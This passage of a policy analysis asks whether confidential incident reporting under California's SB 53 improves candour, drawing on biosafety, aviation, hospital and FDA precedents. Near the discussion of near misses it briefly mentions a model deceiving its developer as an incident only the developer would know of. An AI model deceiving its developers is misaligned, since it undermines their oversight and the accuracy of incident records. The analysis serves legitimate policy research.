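A laboratory that reports a theft must give the building and room from which the material disappeared. If it still keeps anthrax there, publishing the room number could help another thief. Scientific papers may already reveal that the laboratory works with anthrax, but probably not where it keeps the vials. The security argument clearly applies here, and a court applying the EU's rules would probably accept it too. But the CDC could protect the location by blacking out one line, whereas the exemption requires it to withhold the entire notice.

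Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights through a fault in a developer's login system, and engineers have not yet fixed it. Security is again a better reason than trade secrecy to keep the report confidential, because publishing the fault could help more intruders get in. The weights are valuable trade secrets, but the report does not need to contain them, and a competitor would have no reason to copy a faulty login system.

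Keeping the fault secret from everyone could also be dangerous, because other developers may use the same login software. The working group advises warning those who can fix a weakness before telling the public, which would address this danger. SB 53 does not list other developers among the recipients of a report, but Cal OES could probably warn them without sending it to them.

In California, a developer does not have to report a theft of weights that injures nobody, so there might be no developer report for the exemption to protect. The exemption would still cover an employee's report of the fault under the act's whistleblower provisions.

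A year after the same weakness is repaired, the developer has replaced its login system and other companies have had time to check theirs. An attacker would learn little from the report, which still contains no obvious trade secret. The Commission would struggle to justify withholding the description of the fault under the EU's rules. Cal OES could still refuse to release any of the report if the theft had led to an injury and the developer had reported it.

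The best argument for that refusal is that secrecy may encourage candor. The next company with a faulty login system might describe it more frankly if the first company's report had stayed secret. An official could also argue that old reports reveal a company's habits, such as how slowly it repairs known faults. That might justify withholding particular passages of a report if the company had not changed its habits, but it is a weak reason to withhold every page indefinitely.

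A journalist might ask only whether a named developer reported an incident in March. Confirming that an incident occurred could do harm while the developer was still trying to catch an intruder, who might destroy evidence after learning that the developer had noticed the intrusion. This danger fits California's concern about compromising the response to an incident, but it should end once the response is over. Disclosing the date might also damage the company's reputation, but that would not make the date a trade secret.

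The fact that an incident occurred can be more sensitive for a laboratory than for an AI developer. Announcing that a named university has lost a vial of anthrax reveals that it holds anthrax, and perhaps that its security is poor. AI developers advertise their models, so confirming an incident usually gives a thief less useful information. Even so, a company may want to hide this fact more than any other, because disclosing it would prompt journalists and customers to ask what happened. The argument that secrecy encourages candor is therefore strongest for this fact, but so is the case for scrutiny, because people cannot ask about an incident they have never heard of.

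### Is the select agent rule a precedent for AI?

The select agent exemption is a reasonable precedent for protecting the security details in an AI incident report. Stolen model weights, like a stolen pathogen, can be copied, and the owner may never recover every copy. It makes sense to withhold details that would help either kind of thief get in. California's official reason for secrecy is public safety, so supporters of SB 53 can fairly cite the 2002 act as an earlier law with a similar aim.

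The select agent exemption is a weaker precedent for the claim that secrecy makes companies candid. Congress passed it in response to bioterrorism, and nothing in the act's text indicates that lawmakers had studied whether laboratories would otherwise hide their accidents. Much of the information they protected, such as which organisation holds which pathogen, has no close equivalent in AI. The public already knows which companies develop frontier models and usually knows the models' names.

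California made AI incident reports about as secret as select agent reports, but without the inspections that make it easier to check a laboratory's account. Select agent laboratories must admit federal inspectors, who may find what a laboratory left out of a Form 3, and Congress left much of each inspection report available through public records requests. SB 53 does not create an inspectorate, and legislators removed the independent audits that an earlier version would have required.

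The best reply is that the law's effects do not depend on Congress's motives. A laboratory director deciding what to write on a Form 3 needs to know only that a journalist cannot obtain the form through FOIA, not why Congress exempted it. If people are more honest when they fear publicity less, the exemption should make them more honest even if Congress meant it to guard against theft. The act's structure also suits the purpose of encouraging candor, whether or not Congress intended it, because it protects what laboratories admit more fully than what inspectors discover.

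Supporters can add that, for more than two decades under the program, laboratories have filed reports, the government has investigated them, and Congress has received summaries. This shows that a government can use a report effectively even if the public cannot read it.

This reply is right about motives, and it shows that mandatory reporting and secrecy can coexist. But laboratories also report because the law requires it and inspectors may catch them if they don't, so the program's survival cannot show how much the exemption adds to those pressures. To rely on the select agent rule as a precedent for candor, California would need evidence that laboratories report more, or more honestly, because the public cannot read their reports.

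## Does confidentiality make reporting more frequent and more candid?

The argument for confidentiality is that publicity harms those who report incidents, which deters reporting, and that keeping reports secret removes the harm, so regulators learn more. Aviation regulators have acted on this argument for half a century, mostly with pilots and air traffic controllers. Their experience suggests that publicity deters people from reporting. But the successful aviation schemes also promised not to punish the reporter, and they dealt mainly with close calls rather than incidents in which a company had hurt someone.

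### The argument, premise by premise

A company that admits to an accident may lose customers, investors and staff, and may face lawsuits. Sometimes a public report does a company little harm, because honesty earns trust or the news would come out anyway. A company that expects credit for its honesty can still publish its own account under a confidential system. Confidentiality matters only to companies that expect publicity to hurt them, and there are surely some.

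It is less clear that publicity deters reports that the law requires. A pilot can ignore a voluntary scheme without consequence, but a developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law. The usual argument for still offering the developer something in return for reporting is that people break rules when they expect to get away with it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written for the Governor's working group, cites evidence of low compliance even with some legal duties, such as reporting bad reactions to vaccines. It suggests that reporting may work better when reporters share the regulator's interest in fixing a problem, or when they receive a safe harbor or another incentive.

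This answer shows that a duty to report may need support, but it doesn't show that confidentiality is the right kind. A legislature could instead raise the fine or hire inspectors, without keeping reports from the public. Kolt and colleagues, for instance, suggest legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it.

Confidentiality also removes only some of the risks of reporting, since leaks, lawsuits and fines remain possible, and a company may doubt that officials can keep a secret. Defenders can reply that confidentiality only has to leave companies better off reporting incidents than hiding them, and that an authority can earn trust over time. According to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, the director of the main American aviation reporting scheme said it had never violated a reporter's confidentiality in 36 years and a million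 reports.

Finally, confidentiality might bring an authority more reports but leave it less well informed, because outsiders cannot correct reports they cannot read. Bommasani and colleagues note that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from a technology, especially when governments have limited resources. The objection is weak if publicity would have kept most companies from reporting, since outsiders would then have had few reports to correct. It is stronger if companies would have reported anyway, or if nobody at the agency has the time and expertise to question the reports.

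### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a firm cares only about money and must decide whether to report an incident. It reports when

c + sL < d(F + M)

The left side is the expected cost of reporting, where c is the cost of filing, s is the chance that the report becomes public, and L is the loss from publicity. The right side is the expected cost of hiding the incident, where d is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, F is the fine for failing to report, and M is the firm's other losses if that happens.

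The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars: c = 0.2, L = 50, F = 1 (the maximum under SB 53) and M = 80. M is larger than L because customers would learn about the cover-up as well as the incident.

| Illustration | s | d | Cost of reporting | Cost of hiding | The firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | 1 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 40.5 | Hides the incident |
| Confidential report | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 40.5 | Reports it |
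| Confidential report, and concealment is safer | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.2 | 4.05 | Hides the incident |

Confidentiality cuts the firm's cost of reporting from $50.2 million to $5.2 million, so the firm reports the incident. But if confidentiality also makes concealment safer, by cutting the chance of discovery from 50 percent to 5 percent, the firm goes back to hiding it.

Secrecy could make it safer for developers to conceal incidents, because outsiders cannot tell who has reported. If reports were public, a nurse who knew about an AI system's attack on her hospital could look for the developer's report and complain if there was none. People also learn what to look for from published reports, so an engineer who reads about a fault at one company may recognise it at another.

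On these numbers, however, with s at 0.1, the firm reports as long as the chance of discovery exceeds about 6.4 percent, so secrecy would have to cut that chance nearly eightfold from 50 percent before the firm stopped reporting. Incidents that outsiders were never likely to discover, such as one on a developer's own servers, are a greater problem. If the chance of discovery, d, is 0.05 from the start, the firm hides the incident whether reports are public or confidential.

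A larger fine can also make a firm report, even without confidentiality. If the report were public and the chance of discovery were 50 percent, the firm in the first row would report if the fine exceeded $20.4 million. With a fine of $600 million, close to the EU maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, it would report publicly even if the chance of discovery were only 7.4 percent. The objection that a legal duty should not need an inducement is therefore much stronger in the EU than in California, where the fine is about 1 percent of what the firm stands to lose.

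The inequality leaves out any penalties the firm would face because its report revealed a violation. An expected $40 million in such penalties would raise the cost of a confidential report to $45.2 million, and the firm would then hide the incident even if the chance of discovery were 50%. Immunity (a promise not to punish the reporter) would reduce that $40 million, but confidentiality would not.

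A firm that decides to report must still decide how much to admit. Suppose staff ignored a warning, and publicity about this would cost the firm another $20 million. With s at 0.1, including the warning in the report costs $2 million on average. If the firm has a 2 percent chance of being caught leaving it out, and would then lose $30 million, omitting it costs $0.6 million on average. The firm therefore files the report without the warning. Confidentiality can be strong enough to get a firm to report but too weak to make the report candid.

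### The American aviation scheme

In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet hit high ground in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. United Airlines had a similar incident that October, but according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it shared the information only within the company.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting program in 1975. The program received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an aircraft owners' and pilots' association. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes the lack of support partly to distrust. Pilots and controllers believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study of near collisions. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the recipient of the reports.

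In April 1976, NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an intermediary. Pilots who file a report write their name on a detachable strip. An analyst may call with questions, then removes everything that could identify the pilot and returns the strip as proof of filing. NASA later destroys the original. In the early years, analysts wanted to call about 16 percent of the people who filed reports and reached 70 percent of those, so they could ask about gaps in a report while they still had the person's contact details.

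Billings, who managed the project at NASA, counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter, of which 1,407 contained information relevant to air safety. The designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year but received more than 5,000.

The jump from none to 1,464 does not prove the value of confidentiality, because several things changed at once. NASA replaced the FAA as the recipient, the FAA offered strong protection from punishment, and the main aviation organisations urged their members to take part. Any of these might explain much of the increase.

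The later totals are also hard to interpret. NASA received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, but reporting has also become easier because people can now file online. The number of reports fell by 39 percent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. That drop is not evidence that pilots had become less honest. An online guide to the scheme, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns against statistical claims based solely on the number of reports received.

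There is better evidence that pilots and controllers were candid. Of the first 16,000 reports, more than 11,000 involved human error, which people seldom volunteer if they expect to suffer for it. A committee of the scheme's users and sponsors reviewed it in 1979 and called the reports "plain truth recitations". But nobody had systematically compared the reports with independent accounts of the same flights. NASA removed identifying details, which encourages candor but would have made such a comparison hard.

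People also disagreed about whether the government was learning anything from the reports. FAA administrator Langhorne Bond said in 1979 that his regional directors all thought the reports had given them no significant new information. The aviation organisations said the opposite. Billings reports that in the first quarter NASA sent 130 bulletins about possible hazards and received 108 responses, and that in 70 of those cases someone was taking action.

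### What happened when Denmark opened its files

Denmark's experience is the closest thing to a test of how publicity alone affects reporting. In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced the country's aviation authority to disclose the contents of reports it had received. Airlines and other operators criticized the authority, and Denmark's accident investigators stopped sending it supplementary information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors.

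This drop is good evidence that publicity deters reports. Pilots had no guarantee against prosecution before or after 1997, so a change in immunity cannot explain the drop. But this is a single case from a small country, and the authority that described it had wanted a new law. Christensen gives no raw counts, so we cannot tell whether the fall was part of a longer trend. Reporting was also voluntary at the time, so pilots could stop without risking a penalty.

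The Danish parliament unanimously changed the law on civil aviation reporting in 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, describes three changes that took effect together in August 2001. Reporting became compulsory, officials could no longer lawfully disclose a report, and prosecutors could not use it against the person who filed it.

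Reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75 percent, and the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Part of the increase may have been a recovery from an earlier fall. If flight reports were still at half their 1996 level just before the new law, a 75 percent rise would have brought them to only 88 percent of that level. This comparison is rough because the figures for the fall and the rise may not cover the same kinds of report.

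GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of aviation specialists, says controllers at Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, filed 980 reports in the first year under the new law. Of these, 40 to 50 concerned losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. The 15 reports filed the year before also concerned losses of separation, so reports of that kind roughly tripled. Most of the other reports in the first year described events that controllers had not previously reported.

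Tripling is still a large improvement, but secrecy may not explain most of it. Controllers who failed to report now risked punishment, and Naviair's investigators examined radar and voice recordings of losses of separation, so a controller who left something out could expect them to notice. Denmark made reporting less risky for controllers while keeping the chance of discovery high.

Reports also helped the authority trace a problem with aircraft straying onto runways largely to leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout, and it ran a safety campaign. According to Christensen, incidents of this kind in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to nine in 2006. Pilots may have reported fewer of these incidents, but the total number of reports held up at about 3,700 a year, and there is no obvious reason for pilots to have become so much more secretive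 about this one kind.

### Fear of publicity and fear of punishment

Dekker and Laursen write that reporting systems that became confidential "all show a huge increase" in willingness to report. They cite two accounts as examples, one of them by Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, whose work also supplied GAIN's figures. Both publications therefore draw partly on the same case, that of Denmark, which introduced confidentiality together with immunity and a legal duty to report.

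Dekker and Laursen also say that reports fall sharply, or stop, when contributors to a confidential system face exposure through court proceedings. But a court case threatens people with punishment as well as publicity, so the two effects are hard to separate. The same difficulty arises in the Netherlands, where police prosecuted three controllers in 2000 over a runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. FlightGlobal cites the effect on Dutch incident reporting as evidence that harsh punishment teaches staff to avoid drawing attention to themselves. Moxon describes a workshop at which European officials agreed that unwarranted prosecution discourages open reporting. Neither account shows what would have happened if the controllers had faced newspaper coverage without prosecution.

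New Zealand offers some evidence that fear of punishment deters reporting more than fear of publicity. Its aviation authority removes a reporter's identity on request, but GAIN says people rarely ask. If publicity had been the main fear, more people would presumably have asked. The authority believed that many in the industry still hesitated to report because the law allowed prosecution for mere carelessness, and it wanted Parliament to limit the offence to recklessness.

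Britain also combined a legal duty to report with a promise of leniency. Its aviation authority said it would not normally prosecute unpremeditated breaches that it learned about only through a report, unless they amounted to gross negligence. British and New Zealand officials evidently thought that a duty to report needed an inducement, but they emphasised leniency rather than confidentiality.

The United States nearly tested secrecy without immunity. Under the original ASRS rules, a timely report by anyone involved in an incident generally protected everyone involved from FAA discipline. In March 1979, Bond proposed ending this protection but keeping the anonymity. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had blocked another 116. One airline had handed out blank forms and told its pilots to file one whenever they might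 have broken a rule.

Congressman John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, replied that the agency had caused much of this damage itself. In about 28 percent of the halted cases, he wrote, officials had failed to ask NASA within the 45-day limit whether a report existed. The head of the pilots' union warned that nobody would give detailed information if the FAA could use it to build a case. Eisenbraun points out that the union head had misunderstood, since the FAA would not have seen the report. His mistake still mattered, because a promise of secrecy encourages people to report only if they understand and believe it.

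The FAA and the scheme's advisers compromised. From 1979 the FAA protected only the person who reported, and it could still find that a pilot had broken a rule. It would not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot had no earlier violation, and the pilot could prove they had reported within 10 days. Reports stayed anonymous, and a regulation now barred the FAA from using them for discipline except in cases of crimes or accidents. The scheme survived and grew enormously, so reporters evidently did not need blanket immunity. But they kept enough protection from penalties that the scheme's survival does not show whether secrecy alone would have worked.

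### Hospitals

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals can voluntarily send accounts of errors to an approved "patient safety organization", which analyses them and recommends improvements. The act keeps these accounts confidential and, with some exceptions, out of lawsuits. As in aviation, the protection combines confidentiality with limits on how others may use a report, so we could not tell which of the two had caused a rise in reporting.

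Hospital leaders generally believe that publicity deters reports. For a 2005 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Joel Weissman and colleagues received survey answers from leaders at 203 hospitals in six states with different disclosure rules. Of the respondents, 69 percent thought a mandatory, non-confidential state system would discourage staff from reporting incidents even within the hospital, and 79 percent thought it would encourage lawsuits.

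These were predictions by people who had an interest in secrecy. In states that already disclosed incidents publicly, 22 percent of leaders were willing to let the state release their hospital's name, compared with 4 to 6 percent elsewhere. Experience with disclosure may have made leaders less afraid of it, or those states may have adopted disclosure because their hospitals objected less.

A 2012 study by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services suggests that many incidents go unreported even when reports are confidential. It compared the medical records of Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008 with the hospitals' internal incident reports, which the public could not ordinarily read. The medical records provided an independent count of events that harmed patients, which most studies of reporting lack. Staff had reported only about 14 percent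 of these events.

Staff apparently failed to report events mainly because they did not recognise them as reportable, rather than out of fear. Hospital administrators put 62 percent of the events in this category. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Training and a clear definition might therefore have produced more reports than a promise of confidentiality. The same could be true at an AI developer whose engineers regard a model's odd behaviour as an ordinary software bug.

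### Medical devices that failed out of sight

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their medical devices. It normally puts the reports in a public database. From the late 1990s until 2019, however, it let some manufacturers report well-known problems in periodic summaries, which it did not publish. Manufacturers still had to report deaths individually.

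Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the non-public system since 2016. For surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the FDA had nearly 10,000 malfunction reports in the non-public system.

After a stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the public database and said he found nothing. When he and colleagues surveyed other surgeons, more than two thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew someone who had. Patients could not have learned about the problem from the database either.

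Companies filed a great many reports, which defenders of confidentiality can cite as support. But the law required companies to report in any case, and the FDA had created the summaries mainly to save paperwork on familiar problems. Filing takes much less work (a lower c in the illustration) for a manufacturer that can list hundreds of malfunctions in one spreadsheet, and it might have reported as many if the spreadsheet had been public. The FDA did not run the program in a way that would separate the effect of confidentiality from the effect of easier filing.

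The device program also gives reason to doubt that regulators who receive more information will make better use of it. The FDA held the stapler reports for years before it proposed stricter controls on staplers for internal use in April 2019, the month after the news report. Publicity may not have caused the change, but there is little sign that secrecy had helped the agency act sooner. The FDA ended the program that year and released about 5.7 million reports submitted under it.

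### From pilots to AI companies

These systems differ in who reports, whether they must, and what protection they receive:

| System | Who reports | Is reporting mandatory? | Protected from publicity? | Protected from punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American aviation scheme | Individuals | No | Yes | Largely |
| Danish aviation, 1997 to 2001 | Mostly individuals | No | No | No |
| Danish aviation from 2001 | Mostly individuals | Yes | Yes | Largely |
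| Patient safety organizations | Hospitals and their staff | No | Yes | Partly |
| FDA summary reports | Companies | Yes | Yes, until 2019 | No |
| SB 53 | Companies | Yes | Yes | No |

SB 53 and the select agent program most resemble the FDA program, which offered confidentiality without immunity. But the best evidence that confidentiality encourages reporting comes from aviation, where individuals filed the reports and usually had some immunity.

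A pilot who admits an error may fear losing a licence or a job, but bears little of the airline's loss if passengers go elsewhere. Removing the pilot's name can therefore eliminate most of the danger to the pilot. A company fears for its sales and share price, which might make it more sensitive to publicity than a pilot. But it also has lawyers who can work out how little to disclose, and it can afford a fine. The Danish drop suggests that publicity could deter companies too, but doesn't show by how much.

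The type of event matters even more. Pilots and controllers mostly report near misses, and they share the regulator's interest in preventing the next one. Nobody has died, and often nobody else knows what happened, so an authority has to make people willing to report. After a fatal crash, investigators already know that something went wrong and can examine the wreckage, recordings and survivors' accounts. They have less need to promise confidentiality in return for cooperation, and the public has a stronger claim to an explanation.

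The aviation schemes reflect this difference. If a report to the American scheme describes an accident or a crime, NASA forwards it, with the reporter's name, to accident investigators or the Justice Department. Denmark excluded accidents from both its definition of a reportable occurrence and its immunity.

Most of SB 53's incident categories involve serious harm, and aviation's example offers little support for keeping those reports secret. It offers more support when a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone, because outsiders are unlikely to discover such an incident unless the developer reports it. It would also support protecting voluntary reports of near misses, which California's exemption may not cover.

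## What secrecy concealed in the select agent program

Critics of confidentiality argue that journalists, campaigners and other outsiders find failures that regulators miss or tolerate, and that these failures last longer if secrecy keeps outsiders away. The select agent program is a good test of this argument because its incident reports have been exempt from public records requests since 2002, and outsiders have got around the exemption several times.

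Each step of the argument could fail. Outsiders may find only what inspectors already know. They may also get the same facts from another source, in which case the exemption hides nothing from them. Secrecy prolongs a failure only if publicity would have led someone to fix it sooner than the regulator did. Even if every step holds, outside scrutiny has to be worth more than the reports that publicity would deter.

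### The infections at Texas A&M

In February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University was infected with *Brucella* while cleaning aerosol equipment, according to *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota. Thomas Ficht, a professor of veterinary pathobiology, ran the experiments. The university had to report the infection to the CDC but did not at the time.

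In April 2006 three more researchers tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever, another select agent, as The Dallas Morning News (2007) later reported. The university did not promptly report those cases either.

CDC inspectors visited that year while an employee was at home sick. Over three years they had found many problems at the laboratory, including poorly guarded agents and unauthorised people with access to them. But nobody at the university told the inspectors about the *Brucella* exposure, and they did not discover it themselves, according to Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny*.

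The Sunshine Project, a small nonprofit in Austin that monitored biodefense research, began asking Texas A&M University for records under Texas law in October 2006. On 10 April 2007 the university released emails that revealed the *Brucella* infection, according to an account on the news site Scoop. The university notified the CDC that month, about a year after the diagnosis. On 25 June it handed over documents about the Q fever cases, which it had known about since 3 April 2006, according to the Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)*.

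A Texas A&M official said the university's health policy had not required staff to report mere exposure to Q fever, and that the university reported the cases once the policy changed in April 2007. Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports* adds that officials gave no reason for the delay in reporting *Brucella*. The Q fever defense is weak because federal regulations imposed the duty to report, and a university's own policy cannot waive them.

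On 30 June the CDC ordered the university to stop all work with select agents. A spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension, according to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. Records later showed that researchers had also run high-safety experiments in a laboratory not authorised for them.

Texas A&M first proposed a fine of $10,000. Most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*, although the University of California had paid $450,000 over an improper shipment of anthrax. In February 2008 the Department of Health and Human Services accepted $1 million from Texas A&M. Elsa Murano, the university's new president, said she had offered that much to restart the research sooner, according to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). The university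 held an $18 million federal grant for work on bioterrorism agents, so the suspension of its research probably worried it more than the fine.

The case is strong evidence that outsiders can find what inspectors miss. It also suggests that publicity can speed up a response. The CDC had known about many of the laboratory's other faults for some time, but it did not suspend the work until 81 days after the first emails came out and five days after the university released the Q fever documents. The CDC might have acted just as quickly if the university had confessed privately, but the university had kept silent for a year and showed no sign of coming forward.

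### Why the federal exemption did not stop the Sunshine Project

The federal exemption does not apply to state universities, so Texas law determined who could read Texas A&M's emails. A records request to the CDC in 2006 would have produced nothing, because the university had not filed a report for the CDC to withhold.

The university, not the exemption, therefore hid these infections, even though federal law already kept its reports confidential. This counts against the theory that confidentiality makes laboratories candid. But a defender could answer that Texas A&M was never fully protected from publicity, because anyone could ask the university for its own copy of a report. The theory might work better for a private laboratory, whose files no public-records law covers.

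Outsiders would also find it much harder to catch a private laboratory that did not report an incident. In 2024, companies made up 17 percent of the program's registered organisations and private nonprofits another 5 percent, and some of the universities were private too. The Sunshine Project exposed Texas A&M by using a records request to get its emails, which would not have worked on any of these private organisations and would not work on a frontier AI company.

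Even at public universities, this kind of scrutiny depends on someone with time and patience. The Sunshine Project waited more than eight months for the Q fever documents. The group has since closed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*.

Texas A&M may also have been unusual. According to KentWired's *Texas A&M failed to report safety problems in lab, documents show*, injury and safety records from six Texas universities that did biodefense research showed only a handful of select agent infections over five years. The records would not include infections that nobody wrote down, but they give no sign that universities were hiding many.

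### The laboratories whose names the government withheld

USA TODAY investigated laboratory accidents for several years, and in August 2014 its reporter Alison Young described hundreds of mishaps with potential bioterror agents. The Society of Environmental Journalists (2014) summarises some of the worst. In five incidents, investigators confirmed that workers had become infected or ill, all of whom recovered. In another, a cow in a disease-free herd caught brucellosis because a neighbouring research facility had broken federal rules. Regulators suspended that research and ordered a $425,000 fine.

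In 2015, the newspaper and its sister outlets published a much larger investigation of biological laboratories in general, not just those with select agents. It found that infected mice had escaped, protective gear had repeatedly failed, and a university had repeatedly sent cattle from vaccine experiments to slaughter for human consumption. More than 100 laboratories had committed the most serious safety or security breaches, according to the version carried by the television station 13News Now. Federal regulators would not name them.

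The government cited security and the 2002 bioterrorism act when it withheld the names of laboratories that had faced suspension or other enforcement, according to an extract on SOFREP from USA TODAY's 2016 coverage. USA TODAY obtained the records after winning an appeal under FOIA. They showed that the government had taken enforcement action against the CDC's own laboratories six times over "serious or repeated violations" and had suspended one laboratory's permit, as The Washington Times (2016) reported. The CDC's regulatory history was among the worst of any laboratory operator in the country.

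The appeal may have succeeded because the statute protects inspection records less than incident reports, and officials must find that disclosing a laboratory's name would be dangerous before they withhold it. That is hard to argue for the CDC, because it is widely known that the agency handles dangerous pathogens, and roughly where.

The government had already punished these violations when USA TODAY discovered who had committed them. The Department of Agriculture inspects the CDC's laboratories so that the CDC does not regulate itself, but the CDC still helps run the program and enforces the rules against most other laboratories. People deciding whether to trust it in that role had good reason to want to see the agency's own record of violations. Secrecy spared the CDC some embarrassment, whether or not anyone intended that.

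Officials were reluctant to name institutions even when the facts were already public. Texas A&M announced its $1 million fine at a press conference, but *Select Agents and Toxins*, the penalty list kept by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), attributes the settlement to "A Texas University". Withholding the name could hardly have helped prevent theft.

The newspaper's findings support the complaint that the public could not tell which operators had repeated violations or whether regulators treated all operators alike. They do not establish that secrecy made the violations last longer. A suspended laboratory has to fix its problems before it can resume work, whether or not the public knows about them.

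### Reviews after the anthrax and influenza accidents

In 2014 the CDC disclosed that its staff might have been exposed to anthrax bacteria that colleagues had wrongly believed dead, and that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, a dangerous bird flu virus. In May 2015 the Department of Defense admitted that an Army laboratory in Utah had accidentally shipped live anthrax spores, which went to dozens of laboratories, according to The Scientist. Checks on the Utah laboratory then found anthrax outside its primary containment area. The Secretary of the Army froze work at the defense laboratories that produced and shipped select agents.

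Several reviews followed. The CDC examined its own select agent division for 90 days and published the results in October 2015. Its recommendations included prioritizing enforcement by how dangerous a violation was and looking for links between inspection findings and risk. Two federal panels also reviewed the program at the White House's request, and one drew on comments from outside government.

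The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had raised concerns earlier, in a 2009 report on lessons from four laboratory incidents. It found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking the spread of all high-containment laboratories in the United States and regulating their safety.

The 2016 review *High-Containment Laboratories* looked at pathogens that survive a process meant to kill them. Researchers had little federal guidance on how to check that the process worked, so some checked more rigorously than others. The select agent program also enforced its rules inconsistently. It referred incidents at various laboratories for further investigation, but not two in 2014 at laboratories in the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the regulator, the CDC. This is the best evidence that regulators sometimes tolerate failures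 as well as miss them.

According to the Center for Public Integrity (2017), a later GAO report called oversight "duplicative, fragmented, and dependent on self-policing" and compared it unfavourably with oversight in countries that use independent regulators. The Center also cites a lawmaker who said that figures given to Congress in 2015 showed the CDC had the most rule violations. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found that the Defense Department had made progress on the Army's 35 recommendations after the anthrax shipments, but still called for better management of its safety program.

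The GAO could do this work because the exemption does not keep records from Congress. Auditors with access to the files can do some of the work journalists would otherwise do, and they understand the files better than most journalists would. But they choose a few subjects a year, and several of these reviews began only after an accident had made the news.

Routine publication improved after the scandals. CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* lists the first annual report in June 2016, 13 years after the program began, and one for every year after that through 2024. The timing suggests that public attention helped, though the page does not give a reason.

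Before 2016, the yearly figures went to Congress, and the public could get them only by request. The CDC eventually released its reports to Congress for 2003 to 2015 under FOIA, some only in part. The campaign group Judicial Watch later used FOIA to obtain the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021), which covers 2020.

These summaries leave out a good deal. An early one describes select agents that went missing on their way into the United States, and says that the FBI traced the packages to Belgium, where the contents had been incinerated. Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007), a news article on individual accident reports, describes what appears to be the same shipment and adds that the packages held plague bacteria and were meant for the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology. A reader of the summary would know that the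 system had recovered from a mistake, but not how dangerous the mistake was.

### What the incident counts show

The CDC received 727 reports of theft, loss or release between 2004 and 2010. Henkel, Miller and Weyant analysed them in a 2012 study, which CIDRAP covered in *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk*. The table shows their figures alongside those for 2013 to 2015, from HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017), and those for 2023 and 2024, from the program's annual reports.

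| Period | Releases reported | Losses | Thefts | Infections or illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2010 | 727 reports of all kinds | 1 confirmed, during shipment | 0 | 11 |
| 2013 to 2015, registered laboratories under the CDC | 287 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 215 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 273 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The record is reassuring about the worst outcomes. No laboratory in the table reported a theft, and most losses were paperwork errors, such as when someone used up a vial without updating the inventory. The Federal Select Agent Program says that select agent work in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and made no member of the public ill since 2003. An outbreak would have been hard to keep secret, so this claim is more trustworthy than a count of minor incidents such as torn gloves.

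The headline totals could easily mislead a journalist into concluding that research laboratories had become far more dangerous. Releases appear to have nearly tripled, from about 96 a year in 2013–2015 to 273 in 2024, but 190 of the 2024 reports came from unregistered laboratories, such as those in hospitals. Registered laboratories sent 83, slightly fewer than before, although the earlier figure omits laboratories that held only agents regulated by the Department of Agriculture. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release in 2024, 876 worked at unregistered laboratories.

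Totals also don't show which laboratories had the accidents. From 2013 to 2015, 201 of 275 registered organisations reported no theft, loss or release, while one filed 56 reports, about a sixth of all reports. That organisation might have been the most careless or the most honest about its accidents. CDC officials told the inspector general that organisations with no reports for several years might be underreporting, and might pose more of a risk than those that reported.

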